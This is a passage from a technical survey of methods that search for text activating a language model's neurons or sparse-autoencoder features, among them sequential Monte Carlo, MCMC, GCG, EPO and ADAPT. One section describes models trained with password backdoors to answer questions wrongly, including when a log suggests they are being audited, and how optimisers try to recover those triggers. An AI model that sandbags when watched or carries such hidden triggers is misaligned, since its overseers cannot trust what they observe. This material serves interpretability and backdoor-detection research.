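Beam search uses a similar sample-and-select loop without a trained scorer. It keeps several partial texts at once and extends them one token at a time. Cardoso and colleagues adapted BEAST, a beam search algorithm from the red-teaming literature, to features. At each step, their version samples 32 next tokens from the model's predictions for each of 128 partial texts. It scores all 4,096 extended texts by the feature's activation and keeps the best 128. After ten steps the texts are ten tokens long. The method needs no gradients, only one forward pass for each extended text.

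Unlike the classifier methods, BEAST has been tested on features. On 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, it found a higher activation than EPO for about half of them. It doesn't need example texts that activate the feature, so it can also find triggers that no one has collected, as long as the model predicts them at the right point in the text.

Its main weakness is that scoring the last token leads to the "foo foo foo" failure. Once a text ends in "foo", only another "foo" keeps the score high. The model's predictions do little to stop this, because repeating a word makes further repetition more likely.

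Scoring the maximum over all tokens removes the reason to repeat the trigger, but it can leave every output with the same trigger. Once the feature has fired more strongly on one partial text than on the rest, all 32 of that text's extensions score at least as high as it did, whatever token they add. At the next step, those 32 texts have 1,024 extensions, more than enough to fill the beam's 128 places. Unless a stronger trigger appears in another text in the meantime, the whole beam descends from that one text within two steps.

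Cardoso and colleagues keep the last-token score and rely on inserting tokens in the middle of the text. Their search picks a random position and samples a new token from the model's predictions there. The model predicts this token only from the words to its left, so the token may not fit the words that follow. They also run three separate beams whose texts never compete, so one strong trigger can't take over all of them. They keep the best texts found at any length.

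Neither change lets the search look ahead as a classifier would. "For" has no advantage over "The" until "example" appears, unless the feature's pre-threshold value has already begun to rise. A researcher who has trained a FUDGE classifier could use its estimate as the beam's score, or as the look-ahead function of a particle method, to keep promising texts until the trigger appears.

Even then, the outputs would not be a fair sample, because beam search keeps only the top-ranked texts at every step. The bound that Mudgal and colleagues use for block selection gives a sense of how far repeated selection can drift from the prior. Under that bound, the KL divergence can reach 25 nats when picking the best of 32 sampled tokens ten times in a row, compared with 4.3 nats when choosing the best of 200 finished texts.

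## Resampling a population of partial texts: sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows many partial texts in parallel, as beam search does, but it chooses which to keep at random, in proportion to their weights. With enough texts, the ones it keeps approximate a fair sample from the tilted distribution. Researchers have used SMC with language models to control toxicity, sentiment, code and mathematics, and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to grammar. No published work appears to have used it on a neuron or SAE feature, so the results below come from other tasks, and the calculations for features are inferred from how the method works.

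### Extending, weighting and copying

The program starts N texts, all empty or all beginning with the same prefix. At each step, it samples one more token for every text from a proposal distribution q, which can be the prior p itself. It then gives each text the weight

wₜ = [p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)] · [gₜ(x₁ … xₜ) / gₜ₋₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)],

where gₜ is a score for partial texts of length t. The first ratio corrects for sampling from something other than the prior, and the second measures how much the new token improved the score.

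Finally, the program resamples by drawing N texts from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Texts with high weights usually get several copies, and those with low weights often disappear. The program then resets the weights to 1 and extends each copy independently from the next token on.

For a feature scored by its maximum activation, the natural score is gₜ = exp(β mₜ), where mₜ is the highest activation so far. If the program samples from the prior, the first ratio is 1 and the weight becomes

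wₜ = exp(β (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)).

A token that doesn't raise the maximum gets a weight of 1. At β = 1, a token that raises it by 2 gets a weight of e², or about 7.4. The product of the weights along a text is exp(β (mₙ − m₀)), because the intermediate maxima cancel. Here mₙ is the activation score f(x) of the finished text, and the starting value m₀ is the same for every text, so the prior times this product is proportional to p(x) exp(β f(x)), the tilted distribution.

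The cancellation also works if the score is the activation on the last token, but this wastes copies. If the neuron or feature fired at token 10 but not at token 11, the program would copy the text and the copies would then lose their gain in score.

SMC needs little more compute than ordinary sampling. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) store the model's keys and values in a tree of shared prefixes, so the model doesn't have to reprocess copied text. They say the method takes about as much compute as beam search.

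### Effective sample size, and how a population collapses

Unequal weights mean that a few texts count for most of the sample. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ²,

where Wᵢ is the weight of text i divided by the sum of all the weights. ESS equals N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. Many implementations resample only when it falls below a chosen threshold, because each resampling step discards some texts by chance.

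If the feature has just fired with an activation of 3 on one of four partial texts and hasn't fired on the others, the weights at β = 1 are 1, 1, 1 and e³, or about 20.1. The firing text has 87% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 23.1² / 406.4, or about 1.3. Resampling four texts produces 3.5 copies of the firing text on average, with at least three copies 92% of the time and four copies 57% of the time.

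Most of the survivors then contain the same trigger in the same context and differ only in their endings, which come after the peak. The four finished texts therefore give a researcher only one observation of what makes the feature fire. This is called collapse, and it can happen even when the tilted distribution contains many triggers. With 4,000 texts and the same proportion firing, about 1,000 separate texts would share the heavy weight, and their triggers could be quite different.

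### Why a sparse feature makes it worse

Until the feature fires on some text, every weight is 1 and SMC is the same as plain sampling. Suppose a feature fires independently on 1 token in 10,000, and SMC generates 200 texts of 50 tokens each. The chance that the feature fires on at least one text is 63%, the same as for 200 ordinary samples.

When one text does fire, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, against 1 for each of the others. After resampling, copies of it fill about 198 of the 200 places. Ordinary sampling with the same compute would have found one firing text on average. SMC also finds one, but returns it in about 198 versions. The search for other triggers nearly stops, because only about two texts that haven't fired remain.

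Lowering β to 0.3 would reduce the firing text's share of places to about 9%, but it would also change the target distribution to one consisting mostly of texts in which the feature doesn't fire. Enlarging the population works, but the method then needs as many texts as rejection sampling to find the same number of independent firings.

Lew and colleagues try to preserve variety by resampling without replacement. Their program extends each text in K ways and then chooses N distinct texts from the resulting N × K, adjusting the weights so that the estimates stay correct. This prevents identical copies but only delays the takeover. In the four-text example with K = 3, if no activation rises further, the firing text's descendants, which all share its trigger, fill three of the four places after one round and 3.5 on average after two.

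*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the duplicates. After resampling, its program proposes a new final block of text for each duplicate with a low reward, and accepts or rejects the block by a rule that preserves a target distribution. The duplicates that matter for a feature have high scores, so this program would not revise them. Revising them anyway would rarely help, because at β = 1 a new block sampled from the prior that lowers the activation from 10 to 0 is accepted with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

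A simpler safeguard is to run several separate populations, as Cardoso and colleagues do with their beams. This finds no more triggers than plain sampling, but it keeps the ones it finds.

### Weighting texts by what they could become

The better solution is to separate promising texts from the others before the feature fires. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, do this with a "twist" function, which replaces the score so far with an estimate of the future score. The ideal twist is

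gₜ*(x₁ … xₜ) = Σ p(ending | x₁ … xₜ) exp(β f(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible ending. It is the average of exp(β f) over all the ways the prior could finish the text. For the threshold distribution, it becomes the probability of success that a FUDGE classifier estimates.

For the "example" neuron discussed earlier, this probability was 0.40 after "For" and 0.01 after "The", with an average of about 0.03 before the first word. The twist would therefore give a text that begins with "For" a weight of 13.6 before the neuron has fired. When the text continues with "example", the probability rises from 0.40 to 1, which multiplies the weight by only 2.5. In a population of 200, about ten separate texts would begin with "For", so the takeover would start from about ten texts instead of one.

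The twist can also guide the choice of tokens. If the program samples each token v with probability proportional to p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · gₜ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ v), the weight becomes

wₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) gₜ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ v) / gₜ₋₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which is the same whichever token the program picks. With an ideal twist, this weight equals 1 at every step and the program never needs to copy anything. With an imperfect one, the weights correct its errors, and at the last token the program replaces the estimate with the measured exp(β f(x)). FUDGE chooses tokens in the same way but has no such correction. The correction can only act on texts that the program has written, however, so a trigger that the twist makes very unlikely will still be missing from a small population.

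Only the final score has to be exact, so the program can use almost anything as a twist before the last step. For an SAE feature, the twist that takes the least compute would be the feature's value before its threshold is applied. The thresholded activation would then replace that value in the last weight. As with early stopping, this helps only if the value rises before the feature fires.

### Learning the look-ahead

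Zhao and colleagues train a small network as the twist. Their contrastive method raises the network's output on the beginnings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours too much. The loss sums KL(target‖twisted model) over all lengths. They chose this direction of the divergence because it heavily penalises a twist for ruling out text that the target contains, which they hoped would keep early mistakes from pruning texts that would later succeed. The target texts can come from rejection sampling or, when that is too slow, from SMC's own weighted samples.

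The main experiments used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, and a classifier that scored the stories for toxicity. One test targeted stories that the classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples. Weighting complete samples from the model generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists eventually worked, and letting the twist choose the tokens worked with a population orders of magnitude smaller. In that last case, resampling made no difference, because the tokens already reflected the look-ahead.

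Other tests compared ways of learning the twist. The table gives KL(target‖q) in nats (lower is better) for texts sampled with each twist, without copying.

| How the program learns the twist | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Consistency between neighbouring steps | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Classifier separating target texts from ordinary ones (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
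| Classifier predicting success (FUDGE) | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |

The first two tasks had a separate twist for each target. In the third, the model wrote 15 tokens to fit a given 10-token continuation, and one network handled 2,000 different continuations. This resembles training one network for many features, which would spread the compute across them. The errors were far larger in the third task, but the task was also different, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from sharing the network.

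The contrastive method's low errors on toxicity also depended on a fairly mild target. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used the same story model and toxicity classifier. At β = 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories, and the accepted ones had an average toxicity of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 10, the average rose to 0.91 but the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%, which is about the chance that a 50-token text activates a feature that fires on 1 token in 80,000. The twist then had few good examples to learn from, and KL(target‖q) was 7.97.

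Kim and colleagues made the target less rare by fine-tuning the story model on its own SMC output and training a new twist for the fine-tuned model. They adjusted the weights to keep the original target. One round reduced the divergence to 7.03 nats, and a second reduced it only to 7.02. The toxicity of the samples approached that of the target over the rounds, but with a divergence this large, the samples could still miss many kinds of story. The procedure also requires fine-tuning for each target, which would take a lot of compute for thousands of features.

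Their rejection samples can be used to check for collapse. The average similarity between pairs of stories fell from 0.456 for ordinary stories to 0.398 at β = 10, so the target distribution was more varied than the model's usual output. Much higher similarity among SMC samples would therefore point to a problem with the sampler. For a feature, a few dozen texts from rejection sampling could be used for the same check.

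Zhao and colleagues also used a modified version of their contrastive loss outside SMC. In their 2025 work on undesirable outputs, they trained a generator with it because they wanted the generator to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible.

### Looking ahead without training

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate a partial text's eventual reward without training, by having their program write two possible continuations and average their rewards. To save compute, the program does this look-ahead only when deciding whether to replace a low-reward duplicate. They tested populations of 16 texts on code and mathematics. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, SMC without look-ahead solved 79% of the HumanEval programming problems, and adding look-ahead and revision raised this to 88%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the figures were 71% and 79%.

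The reward for code came partly from running unit tests, which is also how the benchmark grades answers, so it was unusually informative for the search. A sparse feature gives the search much less information. If a partial text has a 1% chance of activating the feature, two continuations will both miss it 98% of the time. We can also infer little about features from their comparison with best-of-n, because they ranked the best-of-n answers by the model's own probability and not by the reward.

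A description of the feature can provide look-ahead with less compute. Lew and colleagues suggest sampling tokens from a model whose prompt describes the task and using the weights to correct the result. For a feature, the proposal q would be the subject model with the description in its prompt. In their one quantitative experiment, the goal was to generate a sentence that was likely after each of two different prompts. Proposals that used both prompts gave better results than those that used only one.

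The correcting ratio p/q can vary so much that it cancels the benefit of sampling from q. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the effective sample size would fall to roughly 8% of the population after ten tokens and to almost nothing after 50. Removing the prompt once the feature has fired would limit this loss, because p and q are identical from then on.

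### Estimating how rare activating text is

SMC also estimates the normalising constant Z, which most other search methods leave unknown. The estimate is the product, over all steps, of the average weight in the population. In the four-text example, the firing step contributes a factor of 23.1/4, or about 5.8. For the threshold distribution, Z is P(f ≥ η), the share of the prior's texts that activate the feature at least that strongly. For the tilted distribution, Z gives an upper limit on the same share:

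P(f ≥ η) ≤ Z exp(−βη).

The texts A to D from the earlier table had Z = 5.04 at β = 1. The upper limit on the probability of an activation of 8 is therefore 5.04 × e⁻⁸, or 0.17%, and the true probability is 0.1%. A researcher could use such a figure to estimate how often a strong activation should occur in the model's own writing, even if no ordinary sample contained one.

The estimate is unbiased for any twist and any population size, meaning it is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. For the feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 with an activation of 10, the true Z at β = 1 is about 111. With 200 texts and no look-ahead, no text fires in 37% of runs, and the estimate is 1. Most of the other runs give about 111. In roughly one run in 300, one of the few texts that had not yet fired does so after the takeover, and the estimate jumps to about 12,000. These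 rare runs make the average correct. Without resampling, the estimate never strays as far, so for a one-word feature it is better to sample texts normally and count the firings.

It therefore helps to bound log Z on both sides. The estimated log Z, averaged over many runs, is never above the true value. In the example, the average is about 3.0 and the true value is 4.7. Zhao and colleagues (2024) add an upper bound, which requires one exact sample from the target distribution. The program places this text in the population, keeps it through every resampling step, and grows the other texts as usual. The average estimated log Z is then never below the true value.

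The gap between the two bounds also measures sample quality, because it is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the target and the distribution of texts drawn from the SMC run. A small gap therefore shows, without anyone judging the texts, that SMC samples almost exactly from the target.

For a feature, the exact sample is easiest to get with a threshold target, because the first text that rejection sampling accepts is an exact sample. A top-activating corpus passage would not work, because it was not sampled from the prior. For very rare features, rejection sampling may take too long to accept any text, which leaves the researcher with only the lower bound.

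### Splitting a rare event into levels

Because a threshold target gives no guidance below η, direct estimates of very small probabilities often come out as zero. Multilevel splitting breaks the problem into easier steps by using a series of rising thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < η:

P(f ≥ η) = P(f ≥ L₁) · P(f ≥ L₂ | f ≥ L₁) · …

A one-in-a-million event becomes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each level, the program discards the texts or vectors below that level's cutoff, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the cutoff. For an SAE feature, the levels would have to use the value before the feature's activation threshold is applied.

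Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, come closest to a test on a feature. They estimated the probability that a particular rare token would be a small language model's most likely next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched over input texts often found no text that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the model's final-layer vectors, using gradients to vary the copies.

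Under an error measure that treats over- and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates heavily, the alternative could do better because it tends to overestimate. Their method assumes that activation vectors follow a fitted distribution, so its estimates depend on how good that fit is.

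The same approach should work for an SAE feature, because the feature's value before the threshold is a linear function of the subject model's vector at that layer. But the method samples vectors, and there may be no real text that produces them. At best, a researcher could use it to estimate how rare a strong activation is, without getting a text to read.

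## Revising a whole text step by step: MCMC and gradient token swaps

Beam search and sequential Monte Carlo build a text from left to right, so they choose its opening before they know whether the feature will fire. Another approach starts with a complete text and revises it repeatedly. At each step, the program swaps a token or rewrites a passage, measures the activation, and decides whether to keep the change. After it finds words that trigger the feature, it can go back and improve the words before them.

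Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) proposes random edits to a text and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that, given enough steps, yields samples from the tilted distribution. Greedy searches keep whichever edit scores best. Researchers have used greedy searches to find text that activates neurons and SAE features, but the MCMC results below come from other tasks, such as controlling sentiment and estimating how often a model outputs a rare token.

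### Accepting or rejecting an edit

MCMC methods for text usually describe their target with an energy, a number that is lower for more desirable texts. For the tilted distribution the energy is

E(x) = −log p(x) − β f(x),

which makes π(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)). The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a random edit that turns x into x′. If the program is as likely to propose this edit as to propose undoing it, it accepts the edit with probability

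min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))).

Suppose an edit lowers log p by 3 and raises the activation by 2. At β = 1 the energy rises by 3 − 2 = 1, so the program accepts with probability e⁻¹, about 0.37. At β = 2 the energy falls by 1 and the program always accepts. When it rejects an edit, it counts the old text again as the next sample.

This rule gives the right proportions in the long run. If x′ has half the target probability of x, the program accepts the move from x to x′ half the time and always accepts the move back, so it spends twice as long on x. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the program never has to compute Z. The first texts in the chain still depend on the starting text, so they are usually discarded.

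### Letting a masked language model suggest edits

*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) uses BERT to suggest plausible replacement tokens, since tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would nearly always produce nonsense. The method hides the token at a random position i and samples a replacement from BERT's predictions, which depend on the words on both sides.

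These proposals are not symmetric, because BERT suggests common words more often than rare ones. The acceptance rule has to correct for this:

min(1, [exp(−E(x′)) · b(xᵢ)] / [exp(−E(x)) · b(x′ᵢ)]),

where b is BERT's probability for a token at the hidden position. (The formula printed in *Mix and Match* has the same BERT term above and below the line. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives the version above.) In the earlier example, suppose BERT gives the old word a probability of 0.2 and the new word 0.02. The acceptance probability at β = 1 is then 0.37 × 10, which exceeds 1, so the program always accepts. If the two probabilities were the other way round, it would accept only 3.7% of the time.

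If BERT's predictions matched the prior exactly, the proposal terms would cancel the change in log p, and acceptance would depend only on the change in activation. The prior would still influence the result through BERT's proposals, which would seldom include a misspelling such as "exmaple".

Mireshghallah and colleagues built their energy from BERT's scores for fluency and a classifier's score for the wanted attribute. They started from a prompt followed by hidden tokens and ran a separate chain for each sentence, visiting every position 8 to 15 times. On 560 texts with a target sentiment, an independent classifier found the right sentiment in 65% to 69% of their texts, depending on length, and in 58% to 61% of PPLM's, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier used in the energy rated about 95% of their texts as correct, so the sampler was partly exploiting that classifier's quirks.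 Raters found their texts more fluent than PPLM's at 12 and 20 tokens but slightly less fluent at 50.

To adapt the method to a feature, a researcher would replace the classifier's score with −β f(x). The method needs no gradients, so it could even use the SAE's thresholded output. But a chain would rarely find a sparse trigger, because 8 to 15 passes over a 20-token text make only 160 to 300 proposals. If BERT proposes a triggering token once in 10,000 proposals, only 2% to 3% of chains would try one. The paper's BERT model also handles only lower-case text, which would rule out any trigger that depends on capital letters.

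### Gradient steps on relaxed text

A gradient can point the chain towards the trigger. Langevin dynamics does this by moving downhill on the energy and adding noise:

y ← y − ε ∇E(y) + √(2ε) · noise,

where ε is a small step size. Without the noise, the update would settle in a nearby low point. With it, the chain samples approximately from the distribution proportional to exp(−E(y)). Nguyen and colleagues used an update of the same kind to generate images for a neuron, and *COLD Decoding* (2022) applies Langevin dynamics to text generation under constraints.

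The update needs continuous numbers, so the program has to work on a relaxed text, such as the word mixtures that Poerner and colleagues used. The activation may vanish when the program rounds each position to a single token at the end.

As a toy example, suppose a feature's activation is 16ab, where a and b measure how strongly a token has each of two properties. One word has a = 1 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 1, so neither activates the feature. An even mixture of the two has a = b = 0.5 and an activation of 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4. Following the gradient leads straight to this mixture, but rounding it to either word brings the activation back to zero.

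The fluency term is no more reliable, because the language model was not trained on mixtures of words and the probabilities it gives them may mean little. Thompson and colleagues avoided continuous optimisation because rounding the mixtures to actual words can lose the activation.

Rounding also changes the distribution of the samples, so even a perfect Langevin chain over relaxed texts generally doesn't produce rounded texts that follow the tilted distribution. A program could round the text at intervals and apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule to the real tokens, but it would then have to compute the probability of producing each rounded text, which is hard.

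### Gradient proposals on real tokens

The simpler option is to keep real tokens and use the gradient only to choose which edits to propose. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a sampler of this kind for the rare-token problem that Parulekar and Liu later studied. Its target distribution is the tilted distribution with the model's score for the rare token in place of the activation and a temperature T in place of 1/β.

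At each step, the program picks a random position i and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the token there. The gradient gives a linear estimate g_v of how much each possible replacement v would add to the score. The program then samples a replacement with probability proportional to

pᵢ(v) · exp(g_v / T),

where pᵢ(v) is the prior probability of token v at that position. This favours tokens that are both plausible and likely to raise the score. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then measures the true score of the edited text and corrects for errors in the estimate. To apply the rule, the program also needs the probability of proposing the reverse edit, so it has to compute the gradient at the new text too. The same gradient could drive an edit at every position at once, but the linear estimate would then be less accurate because it ignores how the new tokens interact.

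The model produces the rare token far too often on the resulting texts, so importance sampling corrects for the tilt by weighting each text by p(x)/π(x). For a feature, the weight would be Z exp(−β f(x)). Averaging the weights over all sampled texts, with texts below the threshold counted as zero, estimates P(f ≥ η).

In principle, Z can be estimated from the chain's samples, because the average of exp(−β f) over the tilted distribution equals 1/Z. The four-text example shows that this estimate can be very wrong. At β = 2, text A accounts for 90% of that average but has only 0.01% of the tilted distribution. A thousand independent samples would miss A about nine times in ten. If they contained only C and D in the right proportions, the estimated probability of an activation of 8 would be 10%, when the true value is 0.1%. At β = 1, A has 18% of the distribution, so a thousand independent samples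 would almost certainly include it. An estimate may therefore need several tilt strengths, with strong tilts to find rare texts and weak ones to measure how rare they are.

Wu and Hilton tested their sampler on models with one, two and four layers, along with a second form of importance sampling that uses average gradients to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. They measured each token's true probability on about 4.3 billion random inputs and gave each method about 65,000 model calls. Both forms of importance sampling did better than fitting a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolating. The second form worked better on the smaller models and their sampler worked better on the larger ones, which they attribute to larger models depending more on how tokens combine.

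Their inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or fragments of code, so changing one token affected only that token's prior probability. Under a language model prior, the change also affects the probability of every later token. A sampler for natural text could propose tokens from the language model's prediction given the left-hand context and account for the effect on later tokens in the acceptance rule, but it would reject more edits.

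### Why chains get stuck on one trigger

A chain that has found a trigger tends to keep it. Suppose a text contains "for example" and the neuron's activation is 8. The chain changes one token at a time, so to reach a text with a different trigger, it usually has to pass through texts that don't activate the neuron. If a symmetric edit removes the trigger without changing the text's probability, the program accepts it with probability e⁻⁸ (about 1 in 3,000) at β = 1 and about 1 in 9 million at β = 2. In a 12-token text, only about one edit in 12 touches the trigger, so at β = 1 the chain would keep it for about 36,000 proposals.

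Triggers that fit the same place are easier to exchange, since one edit can turn one into the other. If the activation score is the maximum over all tokens, the chain can also move between triggers that can appear in the same sentence. For instance, it can first add "i.e." elsewhere in the text, which lowers fluency but not activation, and then remove "example" without lowering activation. If adding the second trigger lowers log p by 6, the program accepts it about once in 400 attempts, regardless of β. The chain is unlikely to move from "example" to "ejemplo" this way, because most of the sentence would have to change into Spanish first.

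Running many chains from different starting texts can find more triggers. But if the chains never move between triggers, the number that end on each one depends on where they started and is a poor estimate of how common that trigger is.

Larger edits can help a chain move. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) prompt a large language model to rewrite the entire text at each step, which also lets the text's length change during sampling. They report that this samples from the target distribution more accurately than single-token proposals on two controlled generation tasks.

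On a sparse feature, the gain would depend on how the model rewrites the text. A rewrite that ignores the current text would almost never activate the feature, so the program would reject it, just as it rejects edits that drop a trigger. A rewrite that stays close to the current text would keep the old trigger. The useful rewrites fall between these extremes, such as a translation of the text into Spanish.

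### Keeping the best swap: GCG and EPO

Search methods drop the acceptance rule and keep the best edit they find. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from the red-teaming literature, starts with a text of fixed length. It estimates the effect of putting token v at position i as

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ (e_v − e_{xᵢ}) · ∇ᵢ f,

where e_v and e_{xᵢ} are the embeddings of the new and old tokens and ∇ᵢ f is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. A 12-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 single swaps, and one backward pass gives an estimate for all of them. GCG lists the k most promising tokens at each position, draws a batch of swaps at random from these lists, measures the true activation of each resulting text, and keeps the best one.

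Measuring the true activation matters because the gradient, which describes small changes, poorly estimates the effect of a change as large as swapping a token. Cardoso and colleagues examined GCG runs on 50 SAE features and recorded which swaps raised the activation. Among the swaps that GCG drew from its lists, tokens ranked near the top were hardly more likely to help than those further down, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When the researchers instead sampled replacements from the model's next-token predictions, many of the swaps that helped used tokens that the gradient had ranked very low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

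EPO is Thompson and colleagues' extension of GCG. GCG is the special case with one text and no fluency penalty. In their main setup, EPO keeps eight 12-token texts, one for each fluency weight λ, and repeats two steps 300 times:

1. For each text, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty. List the 512 most promising tokens at each position and create 32 new texts, each with one random swap from the lists.
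2. Pool all 256 new texts. For each of the eight values of λ, select the text with the highest activation minus λ times cross-entropy.

The second step pushes the texts towards different balances between activation and fluency. The last three columns below give the scores of three imaginary candidates.

| Candidate | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
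| P | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 1 | −62 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 2 | −34 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | −27 |

P scores best at the lowest weight, Q at the middle one and R at the highest. A text made by swapping one token in P can also replace R if the swap makes it fluent enough. The same candidate may be kept for several weights, and Thompson and colleagues found that forbidding this made the results substantially worse.

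Both algorithms often stop at a text that no single swap improves. To escape, EPO restarts every 30 iterations by choosing a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeping the best text for that λ, and discarding the other seven. The set of texts is worse right after a restart, but Thompson and colleagues report that it is typically better at every level of fluency within ten iterations.

Restarts don't solve the problem. The 60 runs on the "example" neuron differed only in their random starting texts, yet their highest activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso and colleagues found similar variation with GCG on SAE features. Even runs from the same starting text ended with activations that differed by a median of 20% of the dataset maximum. Starting texts written by a language model beat random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A low activation from a single run is therefore weak evidence that no stronger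 trigger exists.

### Why two-token triggers defeat single swaps

Many words consist of two or more tokens, and a feature may fire only when all of them are present. Suppose inserting either half of a two-token trigger lowers log p by 6 and leaves the activation at zero, while inserting both lowers log p by 2 and raises the activation to 8. The full trigger is a large improvement, but a method that changes one token at a time must first make the text worse. GCG without a fluency penalty scores only the activation, so it does not favor half a trigger over any other token that leaves the activation at zero. EPO also scores fluency, so it selects against half a trigger. A Metropolis–Hastings chain at β = 1 would accept the first half about once in 400 attempts, and would then have to propose the second half before it removed the first.

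Graham and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with its own password, to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained that password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The researchers then ran EPO and GCG with the wrong answers as the target. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither ever recovered the longer ones. Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the complete sequence appears.

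The result may overstate how hard the search is for features, since the final answer is a very indirect signal. In a related test, the model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that it was being audited. EPO never matched this trigger when it targeted the answers. The team then trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, on examples of the trigger. When EPO targeted the probe's direction, the resulting texts led to wrong answers nearly every time. A researcher studying an unknown feature has no such examples, but the feature is already an internal direction that EPO can target. Single token swaps can work if the feature's pre-threshold value rises when half the trigger is present.

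Insertions and deletions don't solve the problem, because the search still has to add the two halves one after the other. The EPO implementation for Gemma 1 2B sometimes replaces one or two extra tokens in the same edit, so it can in principle add both halves together, but this is unlikely without guidance. If each half has a 1% chance of appearing at the right position, both appear in one edit in 10,000. Sampling from a language model's predictions helps more, because the model usually gives the second half a high probability once the first is in place. The search can then complete the word quickly if the first half survives selection.

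### Larger moves: EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and ADAPT

Graham and colleagues created two versions of EPO that can make changes no single token swap could. Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts in order of activation and prompts it to write new ones. Some must be grammatical paraphrases of the texts with the highest activation, and others should test different guesses about what activates the feature. The prompt includes no description of the feature and no corpus passages, so GPT-4o's only information about the feature comes from texts that EPO found. The new texts join the population, and gradient swaps continue from there.

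GPT-4o writes whole words, so its suggestions let the search reach two-token words. If a text contains fragments of legal vocabulary, GPT-4o may write a sentence about a court that contains the missing word. It can also misidentify the theme and steer several texts towards the same mistake, although the search keeps its suggestions only if they score well.

Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting freezes the 25% of tokens on which the feature is most active. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, so that the sentence keeps some of its structure. LLaDA, a language model that predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest. In the 36-token texts that Graham and colleagues used, this keeps about 16 tokens and replaces about 20.

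The method preserves the tokens where the feature fires, but the activation can also depend on earlier words. If the feature fires on "example" only after "for", the program might freeze "example" and let LLaDA replace "for". The feature would then stop firing, and selection would have to discard the rewritten text. Inpainting should therefore suit features that depend mainly on the current token, although the random freezing can protect some of the context. Inpainting also needs an activation for each token, so Graham and colleagues left it out of a task where the target was the model's next-word prediction. On SAE features, both versions beat plain EPO more often than not.

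Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address a different weakness in EPO. EPO's texts all compete for the same places, so they can soon become small variations on one text, adjusted for different levels of fluency. ADAPT starts with a group of texts from each of the three beams described earlier, and swaps never move a text from one group to another.

In each of 25 iterations, ADAPT chooses with equal probability between GCG's gradient swap and a replacement sampled from the model's predictions given the words to the left. Sampling can find punctuation that gradients undervalue. It also takes less compute because it needs no gradients, so ADAPT keeps 20 texts in sampling iterations and 10 in gradient iterations.

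The selection step always keeps each group's two best texts so far. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its proportional share. A group with a weak trigger can therefore keep improving while another group has a much stronger one. However, three groups give at most a few independent triggers, and nothing prevents all three from finding the same one.

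ADAPT also phases in its fluency penalty. The weight at iteration t is

λ_t = λ_max / [1 + exp(−s (t − t_mid))],

with λ_max = 3 in their tests, where t_mid is the iteration at which the weight reaches half its maximum and s sets how sharply it rises. Early on, the search can pass through clumsy texts to reach a trigger. Later, the rising penalty favours more natural wording around it. This could help with multi-token triggers, since half a word costs little while the penalty is low, though the activation still has to give some reason to keep it.

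### What optimising gives up

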